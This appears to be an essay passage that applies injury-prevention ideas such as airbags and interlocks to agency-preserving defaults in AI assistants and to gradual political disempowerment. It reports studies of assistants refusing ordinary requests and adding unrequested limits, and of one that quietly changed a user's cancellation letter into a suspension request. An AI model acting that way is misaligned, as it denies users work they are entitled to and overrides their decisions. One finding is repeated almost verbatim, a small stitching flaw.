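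Vaccines meet all three rules, and they work even in what Sarewitz and Nelson call a notoriously dysfunctional American health system. Teaching children to read depends on training, incentives and organization, and a century of research has produced no method clearly better than the others.

Sarewitz and Nelson's last rule helps explain why automatic braking has advanced faster than alcohol detection. Carmakers already had working brakes, cameras and radar to improve, but they still lack the basic passive sensor for alcohol. Sarewitz and Nelson say that officials should describe this kind of research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, but Congress gave regulators three years to issue a rule on alcohol detection.

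The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had much greater hopes for technology. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he asked whether a technological fix could remove a social problem, or make it easier to solve, without first changing people's attitudes. He preferred the intrauterine device to the birth control pill because a woman has to accept the device only once but needs motivation to take the pill every day. Haddon made the same distinction in his scale from active to passive protection.

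Weinberg cited Ralph Nader's argument that safer cars would reduce deaths faster, and probably more surely, than teaching people to drive carefully. Weinberg added that if people insist on driving drunk, engineers can give them cars that prevent injuries even in a severe crash. He was right about cars in general but mostly wrong about drunk driving, where deaths fell sharply relative to other traffic deaths. Safer cars can't easily explain that difference because they protect people in both kinds of crash.

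Some of his other examples rely on a weak causal link. He suggested, as a "really fanciful" fix, free air conditioning for Black families in the Watts district of Los Angeles, on the theory that riots are correlated with hot, humid weather. Even if the correlation is real, cooling the apartments would not address people's grievances.

*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) describes Weinberg as hinting that engineers could eventually replace social scientists, and perhaps even lawmakers, as society's best problem solvers. But Weinberg himself admitted that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He thought its great advantage was that it could allow time for gradual social change.

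### Most successes combined both approaches

*A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) arranges health measures in a pyramid of five levels. Thomas Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, put poverty, education and other social conditions at the base. Above them are changes to people's surroundings that make the healthy option the default, such as fluoridated water, followed by one-time protection such as vaccines, continuing medical care, and finally advice and health education. He argued that measures nearer the base generally do more good because they reach more people and require less effort from each.

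Frieden's pyramid resembles Haddon's rule but ranks some measures differently. Frieden wrote that people would have to make a significant effort *not* to benefit from a change in their surroundings, which is true of safer cars and roads. He put motorcycle helmet laws and low alcohol limits for drivers on the same level, although a rider can miss the benefit of a helmet law by leaving the helmet at home. His pyramid therefore places law and design together, above advice. Given what seat belt laws achieved, this is probably a better ranking than Haddon's, though Frieden supported it with examples rather than a systematic test.

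Frieden also recommended acting at every level where possible. Clear advice from a doctor doubles the share of motivated smokers who quit, but about 90 percent of those advised still don't quit. Tobacco taxes and smoke-free workplaces reach far more people, and advertising can help change what people consider normal.

Most of the successes in injury prevention also combined built-in protection with behavior change. Sweden built road barriers and enforced its seat belt and alcohol laws. In the United States, gentler airbags and a publicity campaign reduced the number of people killed by airbags as they inflated.

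Combining built-in protection with behavior change works because each can cover a weakness in the other. Engineers made the seat belt effective, and laws got more people to wear it. The airbag then gave some protection to those who still didn't. Collapsible steering columns don't need to be combined with behavior change, since they work without any action from the driver.

### Effects on health inequalities

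A measure that takes effort may give the most help to people who already have time, money and education. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, argue that measures needing little individual "agency", the personal resources people must use to benefit, are likely to be the most effective and equitable. Governments nevertheless tend to prefer measures that demand a lot of agency. *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* offers a way to classify these demands. It counts what a measure requires of organizations as well as individuals, which is useful because passive protection still requires effort from someone.

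The broadest recent evidence comes from *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026), which examined 35 systematic reviews. Measures that demanded little of individuals, such as welfare benefits, housing support and smoke-free laws, reduced health inequalities most consistently. Several workplace, school and self-management programs helped richer people more than poorer people. Programs that demanded more of individuals could still work when tailored to disadvantaged groups.

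The finding supports Haddon's view, but not strongly. Hayre and colleagues adapted Frieden's pyramid before they began and used it to organize the evidence, so the framework may have influenced what they found. They rated only three of the 35 reviews as high quality. Some measures they class as undemanding, such as welfare benefits, take effort because people often have to apply for them. Their main examples are not about injuries.

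For car equipment, the effect on inequality probably changes over time. Suppose 90 percent of people in a richer group and 60 percent in a poorer group wear seat belts, and each group would have 100 deaths without protection. If belts prevent 43 percent of deaths among wearers, the richer group will have 61 deaths and the poorer group 74. The table shows the effect of adding airbags, using the same effectiveness figures as before.

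| | Deaths in the richer group | Deaths in the poorer group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belts only** | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| **Airbags only in the richer group's cars** | 56 | 74 | 18 |
| **Airbags in every car** | 56 | 67 | 10 |

Airbags at first widen the gap in protection, because people who buy new cars get them first. Once everyone has one, they narrow the gap, because they do more for people who don't buckle up. Barriers and window guards avoid this problem because they protect people whether or not they can afford a new car.

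### The politics behind passive protection

Airbags protect drivers without any effort on their part, but getting them into cars took years of campaigning, a Supreme Court case and finally an act of Congress. Safety caps also required a federal law, and Vision Zero required a vote of Sweden's parliament. Weinberg himself conceded that putting a technological fix into effect takes social action.

Frieden observed that less effective measures often need the least political commitment. School programs against smoking are popular despite consistent evidence that they do little or nothing, while taxes and advertising bans provoke opposition. High school driving courses were probably popular for similar reasons.

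Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, explain why such fights are uneven. Each consumer gains too little from a reform to spend much time on it, while a few companies may lose a great deal and can pay lobbyists. Car safety is harder still, because the people a device will save don't know who they are. Bereaved families do know that they lost someone because a device or law was missing, which may be why they have been so important in campaigns against drunk driving.

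Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent years designing nudges, small changes to how choices are presented that leave people free to decide. They now think this work did some harm by keeping attention on individuals (the "i-frame") and away from the rules and institutions people live under (the "s-frame"). They note that the oil company BP promoted the personal carbon footprint, and that packaging companies funded advertisements blaming litter on individuals. Nudges also often achieved little. In 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained most of the difference.

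Their most disputed claim is that individual remedies weaken support for systemic ones. In experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues, people became less supportive of a carbon tax after learning that the government could instead enroll households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the default would achieve. In a Japanese field study, households that reported their own energy saving also became less supportive of a carbon tax.

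Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, calls this effect nonexistent in *The real world of policymaking*. He argues that behavioral scientists' enthusiasm would not make a list of 100 reasons why reform on a problem such as climate change has stalled. Chater and Loewenstein reply that they never called it a leading cause. They cite a meta-analysis which found that people's environmental actions reduced their support for policy only slightly. So the effect is probably real, but small compared with that of direct lobbying. Loewenstein does not want to abandon nudges. He told Bittel, in *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, that they are "great when they actually work" and do not reduce support for stronger policies.

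The history of car safety fits their account of corporate motives but complicates the rest of it. Carmakers blamed drivers for crashes while resisting safer designs. In the 1980s, however, they lobbied for seat belt laws to avoid the airbag rule, and those laws saved more lives than airbags have. Hope for the airbag may also have weakened support for belt laws, so a remedy built into products can distract people from one that changes behavior.

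A seat-belt law is systemic in Chater and Loewenstein's sense because it changes the rules, although the protection is active. Automatic pension enrollment is passive, since workers join without doing anything, but Chater and Loewenstein class it as an individual remedy because workers can opt out. They consider its results disappointing, partly because default contributions are often too low and Americans can withdraw the money early.

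Madva, Brownstein and Kelly go further and argue that every intervention has both individual and structural dimensions, so it makes no sense to prioritize either kind of change. Seat belt laws support the first claim, since legislators had to pass them and drivers had to buckle up. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose between television advertising and police patrols, and that choice mattered a great deal in the 1970s.

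Two other critics, Johnson and Dana, warn that "poor nudging can waste resources; poor regulation can lay waste to us all." That overstates the danger of most safety rules, but the early airbag rule did expose children across the country to the same dangerous design, whereas a useless seat belt advertisement only wasted money.

### Devices that cushion and devices that block

Buyers came to want airbags, which cushion people in a crash without requiring them to do anything. The seat belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until people buckled up, angered owners so much that Congress soon abolished it. Much of the public's resistance seems to have come from being unable to drive without buckling up first.

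In *The perils of the risk-averse society*, a column in The Week, Damon Linker contrasts seat belts and airbags, which work in the background, with a car that detects impairment and locks the driver out, which "overrides the driver's agency." Linker dislikes the idea even though he has never driven drunk.

The objection goes beyond annoyance. The car would check every driver on every trip, although alcohol impairs the driver on very few of them. Drivers can explain their circumstances to a court before being punished, but someone who has had a few drinks and must escape a wildfire cannot explain that to a locked car. Linker also worries about responsibility, because drivers no longer have to decide to do right if the car prevents them from doing wrong. He asks how much more of their lives people will hand over to machines if they define their interests as avoiding physical harm.

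The main reply to the liberty objection is that drunk drivers endanger people who never agreed to the risk, including pedestrians, whose freedom to cross the street safely also counts. The seat belt interlock mostly protected the person it inconvenienced, so the objection was stronger against it in 1974 than it is against alcohol detection.

That reply justifies stopping drunk drivers but not sober ones, so its strength depends on the device's accuracy. Even at 99.9 percent accuracy, most of the drivers stopped would have been sober. The case for the device would be strong if it were far more accurate and the law prohibited collecting the data. Drivers in New South Wales have lived with random breath tests since 1982, though those roadside tests are only occasional.

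Linker's distinction is a little too sharp, because automatic emergency braking also overrides the driver, though only for a moment and almost always to prevent a crash the driver wants to avoid. People seem to object mainly when a device stops them from doing what they are trying to do. That may be why court-ordered alcohol interlocks, which block only people with convictions, cause little public controversy. The history of safety caps also fits this pattern. Hardly anyone minded that the caps kept toddlers out, but some grandparents who had trouble opening them left them off.

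The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only two of the blocking devices were meant for ordinary drivers, and nobody has yet sold a car with the passive alcohol detector. The seat belt interlock was also unreliable, and a more reliable one might have caused less anger.

Seat belt reminders are a compromise between cushioning and blocking. They annoy people who don't buckle up but let them drive anyway. The latest rule has met much less resistance than the interlock did, but its expected benefit is small, partly because most people already buckle up and the rest can ignore the sound.

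## AI assistants that protect their users' agency by default

A student who lets an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude do the homework may learn little from it, and someone who lets one write to an ex-partner may send a message they regret. Users can guard against this by trying a problem before asking for help, or by making some decisions themselves. In William Haddon's terms, that is active protection. An agency-preserving default builds the protection into the assistant instead. Unless someone changes the default, the assistant behaves in ways that keep users exercising their own judgment and skills and making their own decisions.

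The argument from injury prevention to such defaults has five steps:

1. In some uses, relying on an assistant weakens people's skills or leads them to act against their own values.
2. Users won't reliably protect themselves, because it takes effort every time and any single lapse seems harmless.
3. When a precaution takes repeated effort, protection built into the product reaches more people, including the careless.
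4. Developers can build such protection into an assistant's standard behavior.
5. They should therefore do so, and not rely mainly on teaching people to use AI wisely.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but several writers have defended parts of it. New America's *Let's Talk About Seat Belts* (2018) called for "technology seat belts" and said that a real seat belt "doesn't ask you to think bracing thoughts as you drive." But a seat belt has to be buckled, so an airbag would have been a better comparison. The essay also proposed public service campaigns, which depend on changing behavior. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) treats chatbots as products and compares harmful ones to airbags that fail to deploy. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* makes a similar argument about chatbots that act as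 friends or partners.

These proposals mostly address acute harms such as suicide, rather than a slow loss of skill or judgment. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the fifth step. It argues that automation becomes a problem when it substitutes for the person by default, regardless of the effect on their understanding and autonomy over time.

### What the defaults are and who sets them

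An assistant with agency-preserving defaults might ask what the user wants before choosing for them, leave decisions such as quitting a job to the user, and give hints to someone trying to learn. Several people can add or remove this behavior.

The developer sets an assistant's defaults in training. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of replies, train a "preference model" to predict those ratings, and then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Many also train on examples written to fit a document describing how the assistant should behave. A business that builds on the assistant can then add standing instructions, which the assistant reads before the user's first message.

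Product settings can let users choose how an assistant steps in. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that watches people work. Users could let it help directly, make it ask first, or keep it silent. One participant kept it silent so they could explore the task on their own. Another wanted to start every exchange but still hoped SpotMe would step in if they were "completely misinterpreting the data."

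The interface also affects whether people use AI. *Nonslop* (2026) describes a small writing game that offered AI help but discouraged players from using it, and they were mostly willing to do without. This suggests that some people use AI because it is the easiest option on the screen, although the open discouragement probably had an effect too.

Law can apply to all of these levels. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the legal claims that people can bring against chatbot makers, and two of them closely match Haddon's distinction. People can sue a company over how it built the product (design defect) or over its failure to tell users about a danger they could then have tried to avoid (failure to warn).

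Most of the alternatives are active measures. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends teaching users about sycophancy (the tendency of assistants to flatter and agree) and offering them optional usage dashboards and timers. *Safety Nudges* (2026) presents a browser tool in which a second AI model checks a chatbot's replies and warns the user about problems. Users can ignore the warnings or pause the checks. Some companies offer a study mode, which helps only the students who turn it on.

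Showing people how they use AI can change what they intend to do. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants read a report on their own AI use and named one change they would make. Nineteen of 52 planned to rely less on chatbots for personal questions, while seven wanted to use AI more. But these plans may not lead to action, just as most American drivers in the 1970s didn't wear seat belts even though drivers knew they worked.

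Defaults that protect users' agency are less passive than an airbag, which protects a driver who does nothing. A hint prompts a student to think, but it helps only if the student does so. Such a default is more like a seat belt reminder. If the assistant refuses to continue until the user has tried, the default is more like a starter interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the driver buckles up.

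### How assistants behave in tests

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors. It used a language model to write thousands of messages from imaginary users and kept a varied set of 500 for each behavior. Another model scored the replies, starting each at ten points and deducting for listed faults. The table gives the average score across all 25 models as a share of the maximum.

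| Behavior | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask clarifying questions** | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| **Avoid value manipulation** | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| **Correct misinformation** | Writes a dense paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| **Defer important decisions** | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
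| **Encourage learning** | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| **Maintain social boundaries** | Asks the model to become, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Anthropic's models also had the best overall results, but they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1 percent compared with 56.2 for Meta's. Anthropic's models tended to steer the palindrome lover back toward the money. Models from the same company could differ just as much, with OpenAI's o3 scoring 48.8 percent on deferring decisions and its GPT-4.1-Mini scoring 2.1.

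The learning result is the most damaging of the six. These imaginary users had said they did not want the answer, yet the typical reply explained the method step by step and then gave the answer. Giving it went against both the users' wishes and their agency, so a conflict between the two cannot excuse it. The test of important decisions is more open to dispute, because someone who has weighed a job offer for weeks may reasonably want a blunt opinion.

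Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's ratings matched the average human rating moderately well, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each person's ratings matched the average of the others' at only 0.32. The automatic scoring is therefore closer to the average view than a typical person is, but people often disagree about which replies support agency. Each test was also limited to a single message and reply in English.

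*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is larger and covers newer models and longer conversations. It includes 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its 809 criteria are drawn from 26 benchmarks, and some test for a helpful behavior while others test for the absence of a harmful one. The models showed the helpful behavior in 68.7 percent of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1 percent.

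The models did much worse on learning, showing the helpful behaviors in 45.9 percent of those conversations and avoiding the harmful ones, such as doing the student's work, in 16.3 percent. For agency and purpose, they showed the helpful behaviors in 56.0 percent and avoided the harmful ones in 43.9 percent. On criteria adapted from HumanAgencyBench, they scored 72.7 and 45.8 percent, but the scoring and the conversations differ too much from the original benchmark's to tell whether assistants have improved since 2025.

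The transcripts show how models abandon a default when users press them. In one, a simulated user was torn between a secure job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began with a framework for comparing them and asked about money and career growth. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a verdict, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." In another, a student with a deadline wanted a thesis and an outline for a psychology paper. Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it wrote the thesis, the outline and the entire essay, which it introduced as "ready to paste in."

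These users were instructed to push for a failure, and the research team's experts judged that 71 percent of a sample of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The scores therefore measure how well defaults hold under pressure, which is useful because real students also push. Ordinary conversations would probably score better. The ranking of the models deserves more caution because GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored all the conversations, was also one of the ten models tested and came second. Majority ratings from outside experts agreed with its verdicts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed.

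### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read private chats. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer still.

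Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 percent on health and fewer than 1 percent on software. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic interest, sent them and came back for more.

Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted. "It wasn't me," some of them wrote. These rates are low but probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. Even at these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 48,000 of the first kind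 and 18,000 of the second.

The most important finding for defaults is that, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false also got a higher share than average. Ratings fell well below average only when people seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't really theirs, and those people often expressed regret. This supports the claim that users won't reliably protect themselves, since it is hard to guard against something you enjoy and don't notice. It doesn't prove the claim, because the study didn't measure how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

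Training on such preferences won't solve the problem by itself. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and scored the replies with a standard preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering.

### A tutor that withholds answers

The best evidence that a protective default can help people comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes the three groups of students, who were all in Turkey and practiced mathematics. One group had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a version of it with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of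 answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

In practice sessions, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent better than the control group, and those with the tutor version scored 127 percent better. On a later exam without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than the control group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the control group.

Students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group. The safeguards therefore removed nearly all of the harm, but the large gain during practice did not carry over to the exam. Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they would have had little reason to choose the tutor.

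Newer experiments have mixed results on whether ordinary AI access does harm. In a reading experiment with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had worked with AI skipped more of the final problems once it was removed and solved 76 percent of them, while people who never had it solved 89 percent. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found almost no difference in unaided scores, which were 62 percent with earlier AI access and 65 percent without.

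In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students who used AI did better on an unaided test right afterward and somewhat better a week later.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. AI gave the essay writers more time to read, while in mathematics practice working out the answer is the whole exercise. The studies agree more on which ways of using AI go with better results later. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted among students who used it as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. In a puzzle experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who thought aloud to the assistant later did better without it, and people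 who just asked for the answer did worse. This is only a correlation, and stronger solvers may well be more likely to think aloud.

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a remedy. Learners who got feedback meant to prompt reflection on their own thinking handed fewer problems to the AI and then scored higher without it. Rewarding effort had no significant effect. Learners who got the feedback could still get answers from the AI, so outright refusal may not be necessary.

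### Effectiveness times coverage

Defaults seem to be a good way to reach every user. Airbags took decades to spread through the American car fleet, but a company can change an assistant's behavior for all of its users in a day.

A developer can reverse a protective default for all its users in a day by releasing a new model, whereas a new design of steel road barrier leaves the installed ones in place. On HumanAgencyBench's measure of maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored between 89 and 94 percent, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored between 12 and 24 percent.

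Coverage also shrinks if people leave, and those who most need the default are likely to leave first. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54 percent of science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent used it as a shortcut to answers. Suppose a chatbot begins giving hints by default to 100 such students, and 20 of them switch to a rival that gives answers. Coverage seems to be 80 percent, but if all 20 come from the 46 who want shortcuts, the default still covers only 26 of those 46, or 57 percent. Roadside counts of seat belt use overstate protection in the same way.

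An opt-in study mode would probably do worse than this, because the students most likely to turn it on already use AI to support their own reasoning.

Effectiveness is the larger unknown. HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench measure what the assistant does, but not how it affects users. The school experiment did test students, but only on one kind of mathematics exam. Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week, which is long for this research but short compared with the decades people may use assistants. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors checked the AI's messages, calls for studies that follow students for several months. Sturgeon and colleagues want randomized trials of the behaviors they scored.

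Outside education, there is even less evidence of effectiveness. An assistant that declines to say whether someone should leave a spouse may prompt a better decision, or may send the person to a worse adviser. It is also unclear what researchers should measure. Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. By that standard, a worse score on an unaided exam matters only if the student will need the skill. Regulators once overestimated the effectiveness of airbags by a factor of about three, even though they had a clear outcome to measure in deaths.

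The defaults could also backfire if users check the assistant's answers less because they believe it protects their judgment. This would be a form of risk compensation.

### Paternalism

An airbag protects drivers wherever they choose to go. But an assistant that withholds an answer puts its designer's idea of what is good for the user ahead of the user's request. The Cato Institute makes a related argument that because people differ in their values and in the risks they accept, a single regulation will suit many of them badly.

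*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public complaints about assistants that already overstep. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts, and it called the requests procrastination. Others stopped working and told users to enter data into a spreadsheet themselves. A designer could defend each of these refusals as protecting the user's agency.

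Yang also ran an experiment with 360 people on what happens when an assistant disagrees with an instruction. Some participants got a letter that asked for a suspension when the instruction was to cancel. Three-quarters of them sent it, including 11 who afterward said they had wanted to cancel. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent matched the instruction. Objecting openly takes more of the user's time, but it leaves them the decision that a hidden change takes away.

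The best reply to the objection is to fit the default to the task. Ding and colleagues would let AI handle routine, low-risk and reversible tasks almost entirely, but would keep explanation and consent for areas such as learning, health and other high-stakes decisions. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its values for theirs, even with good intentions. They add that for someone in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

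This reply works well where the default does what the user has asked for, as with the student who wants hints. It works less well for an adult who wants a plain answer and knows the drawbacks. For that person, a fair default might be for the assistant to raise the question once and then comply. This takes away very little freedom, and it probably gives correspondingly little protection.

### Commercial pressure and rival products

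If users prefer replies that disempower them, a company that protects their agency may lose those users to a competitor that doesn't. The risk isn't limited to how users rate individual replies. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) followed 51 daily users in three countries, who consistently said that AI made them more capable. That feeling often outweighed their worries about accuracy, but according to the study, it may not reflect any lasting gain in ability. An assistant that holds back could therefore feel disempowering to the people it protects, much as the 1974 starter interlock did to drivers.

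Protective design doesn't always make a product worse. The tutor in the Turkish experiment improved practice performance more than the plain chatbot did, although much of the credit may belong to the teachers' input. Competition also doesn't seem to have discouraged clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models in HumanAgencyBench scored under 10 percent on asking them, while the newest four, from three companies, scored between 62 and 81 percent. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell sharply. One plausible explanation is that the market favors defaults that improve the result the user wanted and gradually eliminates those that deny the user something. Two trends are weak evidence for this, but buyers similarly accepted airbags and rejected interlocks.

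When users dislike a default, a rule that applies to every company would help more than companies' goodwill. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes that regulators recall dangerous companion chatbots as they recall cars, which would set a safety floor for every company. A recall suits a product that encourages self-harm, but it is harder to imagine one for a chatbot that does too much homework, because a regulator would first have to decide how much homework help is acceptable.

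A rule would also cover some products better than others. The three models that scored lowest on avoiding harmful behavior in ImpactBench, at 30 to 40 percent, all have downloadable weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain such a model, so a government can't protect all of the model's users by regulating a few companies.

### Defaults that people can switch off

An adult who can turn a default off has less reason to resent it, and loses the protection only by choice. For children, however, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, recommends restricting high-risk features by default, with controls that are hard to bypass and don't rely only on users stating their age. Its main concerns are sexual exploitation, self-harm and grooming, where hardly anyone would defend the user's freedom to opt out, but homework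 help doesn't need the same restrictions.

Businesses raise a harder problem, because they can remove a protection from people who never learn that it existed. In the Turkish experiment, both chatbots ran on GPT-4, and the safeguards were largely instructions in the prompts. A company can easily leave such instructions out, or tell the assistant to always give a direct answer.

A business may weaken an assistant's protection of user agency by accident. One Claude 3.5 model scored 67 percent on asking clarifying questions, but the score fell with almost any addition to the message, including a request to act as a helpful assistant or to keep the reply short. Many businesses put such instructions at the start of every conversation. Other models and behaviors seemed less sensitive to these additions, and the researchers don't know when the problem occurs.

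A developer could let users switch off a protection for themselves but forbid businesses from switching it off for them. Outsiders would then need to check whether the default still works in the finished product. Current rules require less. According to Tech Policy Press's *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, the chatbot measure HB 2225 requires operators to publicly explain their self-harm protocols and report crisis referrals, but not to publish how they test those protocols or how often they fail.

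## Where the comparison with political disempowerment fails

An assistant that gives hints, or leaves decisions to its user, protects one person at a time. Political disempowerment is the loss of people's collective ability to influence the states, economies and institutions that govern them. It could happen even if every assistant treated its user well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that it could happen slowly, without any machine trying to seize power, and that people might never recover from it.

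### How people could lose their influence

People influence governments and markets deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because governments and markets need them. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have had reasons to educate the population and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence has protected people more than elections have, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

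AI could remove governments' dependence on their people. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing the companies that run them. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Laws written and interpreted with AI could become too complex for ordinary people to follow. This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that waits for people to approve each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals.

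People could be comfortable for much of this time. In a milder version of the scenario, they grow richer but have less and less say. In an extreme one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Rising wages wouldn't rule out either version. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages climb for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

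Part of their evidence comes from "rentier states," which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency to become less democratic as resource income grew. Norway was a democracy long before it struck oil in 1969 and remains one.

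Good institutions can evidently survive when a government depends somewhat less on taxpayers, as in Norway. But Norway still needs its people to do most of the work, and even the Gulf monarchies need millions of foreign workers, so no country has tested what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

The argument also requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every important role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

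### Haddon's strategies applied to a regime

Haddon counted "regimes that may, or do, wage war" among the hazards his ten strategies covered. He also thought societies had flourished largely in proportion to their ability to deal with military and other dangers. The table applies five of the strategies to a government that might stop serving its citizens.

| Haddon's strategy | A political counterpart |
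|---|---|
| **Prevent the hazard's creation** | Not building AI systems that can replace soldiers and police officers |
| **Reduce its amount** | Limiting how much property AI systems may own |
| **Put up a barrier** | A constitution that forbids the government to cancel elections |
| **Make people more resistant** | Unions, a free press, civic education |
| **Counter the damage early** | Courts that can quickly overturn unlawful decisions |

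The list is a fairly good source of ideas, which is mostly what Haddon meant it to be. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose the limit on property, along with human oversight of critical decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue.

Haddon's strategies depend on people being able to get away from the hazard without losing what they want to protect. Pedestrians can stay safe by keeping away from traffic, but citizens who keep away from their government lose the influence they wanted to protect. The government in this example would also have to impose any safeguard on itself, unlike a machine, which a factory owner can fit with a guard.

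### No single cause and no casualty count

Injury research advanced once Gibson and Haddon identified energy as the agent of injury. Haddon proposed defining an injury as damage caused by an energy exchange and apparent within 48 hours. Political influence, by contrast, could take decades to disappear, and unemployment, surveillance, propaganda and incomprehensible laws might all contribute to its loss.

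Counting the victims would be harder still. People who have lost political influence may be healthier and richer than their parents, so two careful observers of the same country could disagree about whether anyone had been harmed. Political disempowerment therefore lacks two of the conditions under which passive protection has worked best: a known physical cause and results that researchers can count.

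Haddon had an answer to the first problem, because he extended his strategies to hazards with no single agent. Just as pasteurizing milk works whichever germs are in it, limits on government power protect people from ambitious leaders whatever their motives.

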